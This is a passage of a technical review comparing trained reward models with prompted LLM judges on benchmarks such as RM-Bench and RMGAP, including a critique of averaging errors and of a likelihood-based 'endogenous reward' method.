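RewardBench differs from the training data in many ways at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, changed one factor at a time. They collected two groups of models' responses to olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The older group solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the newer group solved 42 to 50%. Every test pair has one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so a judge can't pick the correct one by recognising a model's style.

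Judges built on three backbones were trained to write out comparisons of responses, using explanations written by GPT-4o. The training used fine-tuning, DPO or both. A pair counts as right only if the judge picks the correct response in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always picking the first response would score zero, so the scores look low compared with ordinary pairwise accuracy.

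The table shows accuracy on problems that were not in the training data. The trained judges had both fine-tuning and DPO.

| Backbone | Responses judged | Untrained prompt | Trained on older responses | Trained on newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older | 30.8% | 58.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Newer | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Older | 33.8% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
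| Ministral-8B | Newer | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | Older | 40.8% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-24B | Newer | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Every judge, whether trained on older responses or only prompted, was less accurate on newer responses. Singh and colleagues stress the trained judges' drop, which averaged 3.6 points across all three training methods and all three backbones, but the prompted judges' drop averaged 3.5. Most of the drop is probably because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot.

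A better measure of how much old training data hurts accuracy is the gain on newer responses when the judge trains on newer responses instead. This gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, with the smallest gains for fine-tuning alone. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, it was 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Singh and colleagues found that trained judges were usually less accurate on new problems than on problems from the training set paired with fresh responses. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer responses with both methods scored 81.3% on the familiar problems and 71.1% on the new ones, while its untrained backbone scored 37.7% and 38.0%. Accuracy was lower on new problems in 17 of the 18 combinations of backbone, training method and response group, but hardly changed for the untrained, prompted models. This is likely because training on a problem teaches the judge its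 answer, which helps with any later response to that problem. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions, even if all the responses are new.

Unlike Mahan and colleagues' experiment, this one shows no reversal. Judges trained with both methods on older responses still beat the prompted model by 24 to 28 points on newer responses to new problems. The obvious difference is that the task here was always to find the correct solution to a competition problem. The untrained baseline was also weak. It was prompted for a verdict in a fixed format, with no request for reasoning, whereas the trained judges had learned from GPT-4o's explanations. In Mahan and colleagues' experiment, asking the untrained Llama model to reason raised its accuracy by more than 15 points. The scoring also penalizes position bias heavily, because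 a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, and training may have reduced that bias as well as improved the judges' mathematics.

### When the better response depends on who is asking

Unlike correctness, preferences vary from user to user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether judges can follow a change in what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a model then wrote a request that this response fits better than the other three do. In a set about armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal definition suits a request from someone drafting legal documents, and a long, casual explanation suits one from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

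This differs from the usual preference data, where one response is simply better. A judge that ignored the request and always ranked the four responses in the same order would score exactly 50%, because every pair of responses appears under two requests with opposite labels.

| Judge | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar reward model | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
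| Qwen3-8B, prompted, Yes-probability | 71.3% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 71.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted, 1-to-10 score | 51.0% | 33.4% | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted, ranks all four at once | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.8% |

The first two judges have the same Qwen3-8B backbone, and the trained one scored only 2.8 points higher on average. The gap was widest in writing, at 4.9 points. Of the eight scalar reward models Zhou and Li tested, three scored above the prompted Qwen3-8B and five below it, including RM-Mistral-7B, at 50.0%. The much larger Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four responses, almost matched the best reward model on average and beat it in reasoning by nearly 5 points.

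The 1-to-10 scores look very poor, at least partly because Zhou and Li count ties as errors. When the program could not find a score in the output after three attempts, it entered a 5, which would create more ties. Scoring responses by the probability that the same Qwen3-8B model assigned to "Yes" gave a result 22 points higher.

The reward models had a clearer advantage in stability. Zhou and Li wrote each request in three ways and checked whether a judge ranked the four responses identically each time. The Skywork model's ranking stayed the same for 58.0% of requests, compared with 34.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the Yes-probability and 16.3% for Qwen3-235B. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this consistency, but it might matter to a developer who uses a judge to train a policy, since rewording a request shouldn't change which response earns the higher reward.

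These labels are less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem. Language models wrote the requests and responses, and other language models filtered them. People inspected a random 20% of the tasks. Requests from real users would probably express a preference less clearly, and the ranking of the judges might change.

### How much better data can recover

If narrow or outdated training data causes much of the loss, better data should recover some of it. The simplest remedy is to train a new judge on newer responses. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, judges trained this way did about as well on older responses as judges trained on those responses, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher.

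Training the old judge further would take less compute than training a new one, but the evidence for it is weaker than Singh and colleagues suggest. They trained the DPO judges from older responses further on newer ones. On newer responses to new problems, this raised accuracy by 3.3 points for the Llama judge, 0.7 for the Mistral-24B judge and not at all for the Ministral judge. Training from scratch on newer responses raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points. These figures don't support their conclusion that, for two of the three backbones, further training largely removes the benefit of starting again. The chart behind that conclusion seems to plot the gain over the old judge instead of the remaining gap to the new one. The further training was also short, at about 1,000 steps against 2,800 for a new judge, so longer training might recover more.

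More varied data has helped scalar reward models too. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trained a small Gemma model on ordinary preference pairs and a second dataset that rates responses on several qualities. On pairs like the training data, it scored 76.0, against 73.8 for the next best method. On an out-of-distribution test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 83.2 against 79.6. The method changes the training objective as well as the data, so the extra ratings may not account for all of the improvement.

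Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for the data most useful for training reward models. They collected responses to a broad mix of rewritten prompts and picked out the pairs on which two reward models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, chose the better response in each pair. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of these pairs raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%. Its mathematics score rose by 4.5 points, but its safety score fell by 1.6 and its score for recognizing whether a response stays on topic fell by 5.4.

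The ten reward models in the study varied widely in how often they agreed with Claude on the same contested pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best scalar model in Zhou and Li's test, agreed on only 37.6% of the contested pairs that involved it, while the best of the ten agreed on 91.6%. Such a low score doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing on ordinary pairs, because the study selected pairs on which reward models disagreed. To check Claude's verdicts, Luo and colleagues had three researchers judge 200 contested pairs, and Claude matched their majority on 94.5%. So on the pairs where trained reward models disagreed most, a much stronger model with only a prompt was accurate enough to supply the labels for retraining one of them.

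## Three judging prompts on one Qwen model against four trained reward models

Li and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4, can judge responses from a prompt alone. They tried three judging prompts and compared the model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a public set of labelled responses, with that of four trained reward models. Qwen averaged 64.6% with its best prompt, and the reward models' averages ranged from 63.8% to 70.1%.

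The prompts were baselines for the paper's own method, which scores a response by the probabilities the same model gives to its tokens. That method averaged 70.2%. Researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as the method they propose, and a footnote describes the experimental results as initial. This model might well have judged more accurately with a better prompt.

### How RM-Bench separates content from style

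Many test sets pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. A judge can do well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's manner, without checking whether the response is right. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tried to remove this shortcut by taking both responses from GPT-4o wherever they could. Their 1,327 prompts fall into four domains:

- **Chat (129 prompts).** GPT-4o answered factual questions, and a jailbreak prompt then made it insert factual errors into its answers. Human annotators checked both versions.
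- **Mathematics (529).** GPT-4o solved competition problems several times, and Liu and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each.
- **Code (228).** The procedure was the same, with unit tests to decide which programs were correct.
- **Safety (441).** Some prompts only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. There the better response answers and the worse one refuses. For the harmful prompts, the better response refuses and the worse one, written by an uncensored Llama model, complies.

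Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In chat, concise correct responses average 40 tokens, while incorrect responses with Markdown average 489.

Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect response in the three normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in the three hard pairs. A judge that looked only at content would be equally accurate at all three levels, while one that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones.

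In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a trained reward model gave 4.48 to a correct response saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the response wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, so the model ranked this normal pair correctly by 0.01. A longer version with the same error got 4.66, more than the correct response, so the model ranked the hard pair incorrectly.

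A judge gets credit for a pair only if it gives the correct response a higher score, so ties count as errors. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four domain scores. Since the domains differ in size, one chat prompt affects the overall score about four times as much as one mathematics prompt.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench scores predict how useful a reward model is for training. They compared four reward models' scores with how well the policies trained with those models did on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only four reward models.

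### What the three prompts ask

All three prompts tell Qwen that it is an AI evaluator and list relevance, factuality and helpfulness as criteria. They differ in the input Qwen receives and how it has to answer.

The Yes/No prompt shows one response and asks whether it is good. It requires a good response to address the query directly and comprehensively, with no irrelevant information.

The pairwise prompt shows two responses and asks whether Response 2 is clearly better than Response 1, with "NO" as the answer for ties.

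The pointwise prompt has the model score one response with a whole number from 1 to 10. In its scoring guide, 7 or 8 means a solid response with minor issues, and 9 or 10 means a nearly perfect one.

None of the prompts lets the model reason before it answers. The pairwise prompt forbids explanations, and the other two ask for only the verdict or the number. This is a severe handicap in mathematics and code, where the model has to find an error in a solution of several hundred tokens without writing out any reasoning.

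### The scores

The first four rows are trained reward models and the last three are prompts given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
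| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 67.4 | 82.2 | 71.5 | 48.4 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 88.1 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 63.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 |
| Yes/No prompt | 64.6 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise prompt | 61.4 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| Pointwise prompt | 44.2 | 57.7 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 |

On normal pairs, where style doesn't indicate which response is better, every trained model beats every prompt, though tulu-2-dpo-13b beats the Yes/No prompt by only 1.4 points.

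On hard pairs, the Yes/No prompt scores 57.8%, more than any of the four trained models, and the pairwise prompt beats three of them. From easy to hard pairs, the Yes/No prompt drops 13 points and the pairwise prompt 19, while the trained models drop between 25 and 49. The trained models probably learned from preference data to favour length and formatting, which helps on easy pairs and hurts on hard ones.

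Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Liu and colleagues tested SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which is not among the four, and it scored 69.4% on hard pairs and only 57.5% on easy ones. So the Yes/No prompt leads these four models on hard pairs, but not trained models in general.

The Yes/No prompt compares best with the trained reward models in mathematics, where it is within 4 points of the three stronger models and 7 points ahead of tulu-2-dpo-13b. But even the best of the four trained models was right on only 62% of the mathematics pairs and 59% of the code pairs, so they are a low standard for comparison in both domains.

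### Different models, one order, and probable ties

Li and colleagues ran all their training-free methods on the same backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the comparison among the three prompts is fair in that respect. The trained reward models are built on Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters and a Nemotron model with 340 billion. Because none of them was trained from the Qwen model, the table can't show how much training would have improved it as a judge.

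The four models are also a somewhat odd selection. Li and colleagues call them top-performing, but they rank first, third, seventh and fifteenth in Liu and colleagues' 2024 list. Every figure in their rows matches that list to the last digit, so Li and colleagues almost certainly copied the figures instead of running the models again. The tulu model is a chat model trained with DPO, not a scalar reward model, and its score for a response depends on how much more probable that training made the text.

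The pairwise prompt's score can depend on the order of the responses because its "NO" also covers ties, and Li and colleagues don't describe showing each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge can't separate the responses in 40% of pairs, answers "NO" to those as the prompt instructs, and gets 70% of the remaining pairs right. It scores 82% if the correct response always comes first and 42% if it always comes second. It scores 62%, the same as if it had guessed on the pairs it couldn't separate, only when the order is evenly split.

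The pairwise prompt scored 50.8% in mathematics and 50.6% in code. A judge that always answered "NO" would score about 50% if the correct response came first half the time. The scores are therefore consistent with an even split in response order and a model that mostly could not tell the two solutions apart, but also with a model that guessed.

Other researchers have been more careful about response order on this test. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs each of the nine pairs in both orders, which takes 18 judgments per prompt. Checking both orders matters for small prompted models. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reversed the order of responses across several public test sets, including RM-Bench. Qwen3-8B, prompted to compare responses and answer with a short label, changed its choice on 21.9% of items, compared with 0.2% for a scalar reward model.

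The pointwise prompt's 15.5% on code needs another explanation, most plausibly ties, which whole-number scores often produce and RM-Bench counts as errors. To prefer the wrong program that consistently, a judge would have to be very good at recognising correct ones. Li and colleagues don't report how often the scores tied, so the role of ties is an inference.

If the judge was right on half the code pairs it did not tie, it tied on 69% of them all, because its score of 15.5% is half of the remaining 31%. If it did better than that, the share of ties was higher. Half credit for ties would then bring its code score to at least 50%. The same reasoning applies to chat and mathematics, where the pointwise prompt also scored below 50%. Raising all three domains to 50% would lift the four-domain average from 40.9% to 56.4%. Most of the pointwise prompt's deficit could therefore come from the scoring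 rule and the coarse scale.

The Yes/No prompt scored only 36.8% on code, also well below guessing. Ties are less likely here if the score is the probability of "Yes", as Li and colleagues describe for judges of this kind. They could still occur if both programs' probabilities were so close to 0, or so close to 1, that they rounded to the same value. If ties don't explain the low score, the model scored the incorrect program above the correct one more often than the reverse.

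### The averages do not match their columns

Every prompt in RM-Bench contributes three easy, three normal and three hard pairs, so the overall average should equal the mean of the three difficulty columns. If each domain counts equally, it should also equal the mean of the four domain columns. The overall averages for the trained reward models match both means, but those for the judging prompts don't.

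| Judge | Reported average | Mean of the domains | Mean of the difficulty levels | Domains weighted by number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 67.4 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 63.8 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| Yes/No prompt | 64.6 | 60.5 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
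| Pairwise prompt | 61.4 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Pointwise prompt | 44.2 | 40.9 | 53.1 | 43.8 |

For the Yes/No and pairwise prompts, the reported average agrees with the difficulty columns but is 4.1 and 2.2 points above the mean of the domains. This is probably mainly because Li and colleagues pooled all the pairs. Pooling would make the large safety domain, where the prompts do best, count for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the small code domain count for less. Weighting the domains by their number of prompts gives 64.2%, 61.0% and 43.8%, each still 0.4 points below the reported average, so pooling probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

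A score difference of this size from a change in weighting is normal for RM-Bench. Nandakishore reports that a prompted Qwen3-32B scores 72.6% when averaged across domains and 76.0% when all pairs are pooled.

In the pointwise row, the difficulty columns average 53.1%, almost 9 points above the reported 44.2%. Weighting prompts differently can't explain this gap, because every prompt has equal numbers of easy, normal and hard pairs. The most likely cause is a copying error, since the row gives the same figure, 57.7%, for easy and hard pairs. If the reported average and the other two columns are right, the score on hard pairs was about 31.1%, and scores would then fall from easy to hard, as they do in every other row of the table.

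The Yes/No prompt scores higher than only one trained model, tulu-2-dpo-13b, and that lead disappears when all the judges' scores are averaged in the same way. In the reported scores, the Yes/No prompt is 0.8 points ahead of tulu-2-dpo-13b and 5.5 behind Skywork. With domains weighted equally for every judge, it is 3.3 points behind tulu-2-dpo-13b and 9.6 behind Skywork. With every test prompt counted equally, it is level with tulu-2-dpo-13b and 7.9 points behind Skywork.

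The result on hard pairs also becomes less certain. If the prompts' difficulty columns come from pooled pairs, the extra weight on safety raises the Yes/No prompt's 57.8% but not the trained models' scores. Weighting the domains equally would lower the prompt's three difficulty scores by 4.1 points on average. With a drop of that size on hard pairs, it would score 53.7%, below Nemotron's 56.1% but still above the other three trained models. The reported lead over Nemotron is only 1.7 points, and the standard error of the Yes/No score alone could be as high as 1.4 points.

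Weighting the domains equally also narrows the gap between the prompts. The lead over the pairwise prompt falls from the reported 3.2 points to 1.2, because the Yes/No prompt's poor result on code then counts for more.

### A second test reverses the order of the prompts

Li and colleagues also ran the three prompts on Multifaceted-Bench, which draws on five sources and covers the preferences of many different users. Each item has an instruction that sets the standard for the response, and the judge's prompt includes that instruction.

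| Source of the items | Pointwise | Yes/No | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 33.5% | 42.6% | 55.1% |
| OpenHermes Preferences | 34.7% | 49.9% | 57.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 32.9% | 41.0% | 54.7% |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 36.0% | 46.0% | 56.3% |
| Domain-Specific Preference | 47.1% | 48.3% | 57.7% |
| Reported average | 34.4% | 47.7% | 56.9% |

(The reported averages aren't the plain means of the five rows. They fit a weighted average in which OpenHermes supplies about two thirds of the items.)

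Pairwise prompting does best on all five sources, beating the Yes/No prompt by 8 to 14 points. One reason may be that when both responses are competent, the judge has to decide which one suits the particular user better, and it can compare them directly when it sees them together. The Yes/No prompt asks whether a response matches the instruction perfectly. A model might answer "NO" with near certainty for both responses, which leaves very little to separate them.

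But the result also depends on the scoring. The Yes/No prompt is below 50% on every source, which again suggests that ties were counted as errors or that there was a systematic mistake. The pairwise prompt allows no ties. If the Yes/No judge tied on 18% of pairs, giving half credit for ties would close its gap with the pairwise prompt. The pointwise judge would need ties on 45% of pairs to catch up, and it probably tied on a larger share of RM-Bench's code pairs. The pairwise prompt scored highest, but its 56.9% is only 7 points better than guessing.

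### RM-Bench scores in 2026

In Li and colleagues' 2025 results, a 7-billion-parameter model that had to answer without reasoning came within about 10 points of the best of the four trained reward models, and elaborate style misled it less. The results don't support a general ranking of the three prompts, because pairwise judging came a close second on one test and clearly first on the other. The integer scale did worst on both, probably in large part because of ties.

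Both kinds of judge have since improved, the trained ones more so. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for many of them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted small Qwen3 models to compare RM-Bench responses in shuffled order. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two models before and after training them to write critiques.

| Judge | Trained to judge? | RM-Bench | Source |
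|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | No | 65.8% | *EnGRICH* |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 69.4%, 69.9% | Yue and colleagues; *EnGRICH* |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 67.6%, 71.9% | Nandakishore; Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 72.6% | Nandakishore |
| GPT-4o | No | 72.5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 75.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemma3-12B, trained on critiques | Yes | 74.7% | *EnGRICH* |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on critiques | Yes | 75.1% | *EnGRICH* |
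| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Yes | 82.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.9% | Wu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Yes | 92.3% | Nandakishore |

A prompted Qwen3-8B now roughly matches the best trained model in Li and colleagues' table, which scored 70.1%. In Yue and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B was right on 70.4% of mathematics pairs and 60.0% of code pairs, where the pairwise prompt on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had scored close to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the largest current models could judge when prompted.

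The two scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B differ by 4.3 points, although both are averages of the four domains. Nandakishore allowed the model at most 64 tokens for a short label. Yue and colleagues used another prompt, a different sampling temperature and a much higher length limit. They also raised the same model's score to 77.3%, without changing its weights, by adding instructions developed from a small set of labelled examples.

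Several of these judges share the Qwen3-8B backbone, so they can be compared more closely than the judges in Li and colleagues' table. The scalar Skywork model scores 11 to 15 points above its plainly prompted backbone, and 5 points above the backbone prompted with the added instructions. On Zhou and Li's test of changing user requests, the same Skywork model led the same backbone by only 2.8 points. Part of the larger gap may be because RM-Bench has been public since October 2024, which has given reward model developers time to choose data and methods that do well on it.

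Wu and colleagues' F/S-RM can answer at once or reason first. When it must answer at once, it works much like a pairwise prompt, reading both responses and naming the better one in its first token. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on about 20,000 examples, scores 80.3% on RM-Bench this way. Nandakishore's prompted Qwen3-8B, which also compared two responses with little room for reasoning, scored 67.6%. The 12.7-point difference is a rough estimate of what training adds to Qwen3-8B's score, because the two experiments used different prompts and Nandakishore tested on only 70% of the items.

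## Scoring a response by the probability the same model gives it

Li and colleagues compared their three judging prompts with a method that scores a response without prompting the model for a judgment. The method gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a query and a finished response, reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of the response, and combines these probabilities into a score. They call this score the endogenous reward because it comes from inside the model. Unlike the confidence score used in mathematics, it covers the whole response.

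### From next-token prediction to a reward

At each position in a text, a language model has a context s (the prompt and the tokens so far) and gives every possible next token a number, its logit f(s, a). The probability of token a is

π(a | s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ exp f(s, a′)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Next-token training maximises the logarithm of this probability, summed over the tokens of the training text. For one token, the logarithm is f(s, a) − ln Σ exp f(s, a′).

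Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains an expert's recorded behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. One version searches for a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from choosing a in context s and acting well afterwards. It picks the one that maximises the sum of Q(s, a) − ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) over the expert's choices. (The paper's formulas also contain a temperature constant, taken as 1 here.) This is the next-token objective with Q written in place of f, so the logits of a fully trained model are a valid Q-function for its training text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved the same equivalence at about the same time in *Beyond Imitation*.

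The reward for a single token follows by subtraction. Let V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from context s onwards. The reward for the token at position h is its Q-value minus what remains to be earned after it:

r(h) = Q(s(h), a(h)) − V(s(h+1)) = ln π(a(h) | s(h)) + V(s(h)) − V(s(h+1))

Over a complete response, every V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With the value after the last token fixed by convention, the total is

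r(response) = ln π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

and a constant. Two responses to the same prompt share the second term. The derivation therefore ends in a very simple rule: prefer the response that the model is more likely to write.

Li and colleagues also present the Yes-probability as a special case, in which the "response" is the single token "Yes". In that case, the prompt contains the response being judged, so V(prompt) differs between two candidates and no longer cancels when they are compared. Li and colleagues drop the term without explaining why, so the theory doesn't justify ranking responses by the Yes-probability alone.

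### The assumption about the training text

Li and colleagues prove that preferences computed from a model's logits approximate the true ones, assuming the training text comes from an expert who optimises the true reward with some randomness. Such an expert writes each response with a probability proportional to exp(reward), so a response whose reward is one unit higher appears about 2.7 times as often. The log of a response's frequency then equals its reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so a model that has learned the frequencies has also learned the reward up to that constant.

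Almost the whole argument depends on this assumption, and ordinary text does not satisfy it. People repeat popular misconceptions more often than obscure truths. The assumption also implies that two equally good phrasings of an answer are equally common, but a stock phrase can easily be thousands of times as common as a fresh one. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that a model might reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful.

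The theorem is also weak for long responses. It bounds the error in the preference probability by Hε/2, where H is the length in tokens and ε is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token at any position. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so for a 400-token response the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. The model's probability for every token must then be within about half a percent of the expert's.

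### The score used is not the score derived

As Li, Vu and colleagues point out, a plain sum of token log-probabilities favours short responses, because each term is zero or negative. In the example of the 150 km drive, suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.8 in response A and "50" a probability of 0.05 in response B. The mistake lowers B's score by about 2.8 relative to A's. If B's working is also 20 tokens longer than A's, and each extra token has a probability of 0.8, those tokens lower its score by another 4.5. B would then score below A even with the right answer.

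In their experiments, Li and colleagues give early tokens more weight instead of using the plain sum. On RM-Bench, they multiply the reward of token h by max(0.93^(h−1), 0.03). The first token has a weight of 1, the tenth 0.52, and every token from the fiftieth onwards 0.03. The first 49 tokens have a total weight of (1 − 0.93^49)/0.07, or about 13.9, as much as the next 460 or so combined. On Multifaceted-Bench, the weight is 0.95^(h−1) with no minimum, so the first 49 tokens would account for 92% of the total weight of an infinitely long response.

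The stated reason for the weights is that earlier tokens influence later ones, but the weights break the derivation because the V terms no longer cancel. V at the second position now has a coefficient of −1 from the first token and +0.93 from the second, which leaves −0.07. The weighted score therefore depends partly on V, which next-token training does not determine. Adding 5 to every logit at a position raises V there by 5 without changing any of the probabilities.

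The results also suggest that the weights changed the judge's behaviour a great deal. An unweighted sum would almost always score a concise response higher than a long one, so it should do very well on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the correct response is the plainer one, and very badly on easy pairs. The endogenous reward instead scored 86.9% on easy pairs and 49.4% on hard ones. With the weights, a typical 489-token chat response with Markdown has only about twice the total weight of a concise 40-token one, rather than the 12 times it would have if every token counted equally. Li and colleagues give no results for the unweighted score, so there is no direct evidence on how well the derived rule works.

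The paper also doesn't explain how 0.93 and 0.03 were chosen, or why the other test needed different values. If they were the most accurate of several settings tried, then the judge was tuned on labelled test pairs. Tuning two numbers can't fit 1,327 prompts individually, but it could easily change the average by a point or two. The method is training-free in that the model's weights stay fixed, but it may still depend on labels.

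The term is also hard to apply to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because its developers followed next-token training with reinforcement learning, partly on preferences. The theory covers models trained only to predict the next token, but the probabilities used in the experiments already reflect preference data.

### The RM-Bench result

The endogenous reward averages 70.2%, and its 0.1-point lead over the best of the four trained reward models is far too small to matter. A judge's verdicts on the nine pairs that Liu and colleagues built from each prompt are not independent. If all nine were right or wrong together, the standard error of the 70.2% would be about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval would extend about 2.5 points either way. These figures are upper limits, but no realistic correction would shrink them enough to make a 0.1-point lead meaningful.

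Skywork's reported average is the mean of its four domain scores, but the average reported here, like those for the prompted judges, is not, so which judge leads depends on the averaging rule.

| Average | Endogenous reward | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| Domains count equally | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| Prompts count equally | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Domains count equally, chat left out | 67.0% | 70.3% |

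The endogenous reward ranks as high as it does because of chat, where it scored 84.7% and the best trained model scored 71.2%. It scored 91.2% on safety, second to Skywork, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. Without chat, it would rank below three of the four trained models.

The chat pairs probably suit a likelihood score because their wrong answers are correct ones with errors inserted, and an inserted error tends to replace a probable word with an improbable one. In mathematics and code, the wrong response contains a mistake that a language model made without being asked to, and another language model can give such mistakes a high probability. Most errors in actual use are of this second kind, so the mathematics and code scores are probably a better guide than the chat score.

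Comparing the endogenous reward with the judging prompts is fairer, since both use the same model. The endogenous reward beat the best prompting method by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. On Multifaceted-Bench it averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for pairwise prompting, and its lead ranged from 0.3 points on the UltraFeedback items to 6.9 on the Chatbot Arena items. But part of the lead on RM-Bench could be due to ties, which a sum of log-probabilities almost never produces. As of December 2026, there appears to be no later version of the paper and no independent replication of its RM-Bench score.

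### Changing the standard with a system prompt

Training sets the standard a scalar reward model uses to score responses. A language model's probabilities change with the instructions in its context, so the endogenous reward computed from them can follow a new standard without retraining. Li and colleagues tested this on preferences from four fields by placing a system prompt for one field before each query.

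| System prompt | Academic pairs | Business pairs | Literature and art pairs | Entertainment pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Business | 65.1% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Literature and art | 32.0% | 32.9% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
| Entertainment | 30.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 72.1% |

The matching prompt gave the highest accuracy in every field. On academic pairs, accuracy fell from 76.9% with the academic prompt to 30.4% with the entertainment prompt, so the model's preference reversed on many pairs. On business pairs, though, the academic prompt did almost as well as the business one.

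The system prompts come from the paper that introduced the dataset. If the dataset's creators used the same prompts to generate the preferred responses, as seems likely, the test is unusually easy for this method, because the model only has to recognise which text the prompt would tend to produce. That is a weaker ability than judging which of two academic answers is better.

### Typical responses and good ones

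The basic objection to the method is that likelihood measures how typical a response is. A model will give a high score to a mistake it often makes and a low score to an excellent but unusual answer. The errors can be severe when the correct solutions are written in a less familiar style, as on RewardMATH, where the perplexity score found the correct solution only 2.1% of the time.

Razin and colleagues studied a closely related score, used by implicit reward models such as those DPO trains. The score is β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the change in a response's log-probability since training began, multiplied by a constant. They compared an implicit reward model with an ordinary scalar reward model trained from the same backbone, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

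One theorem compares an implicit reward model with a scalar reward model in a simplified case, where the hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, and both models can fit the training data perfectly. Each token has its own vector in the output layer. When training raises one token's probability relative to another's, the normalising sum cancels out of the comparison, so only those two tokens' vectors change. Two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep equal rewards, and the implicit model's accuracy on them stays at exactly 50%. The scalar model can still rank them correctly if the hidden representations place good and bad responses in suitably different regions.

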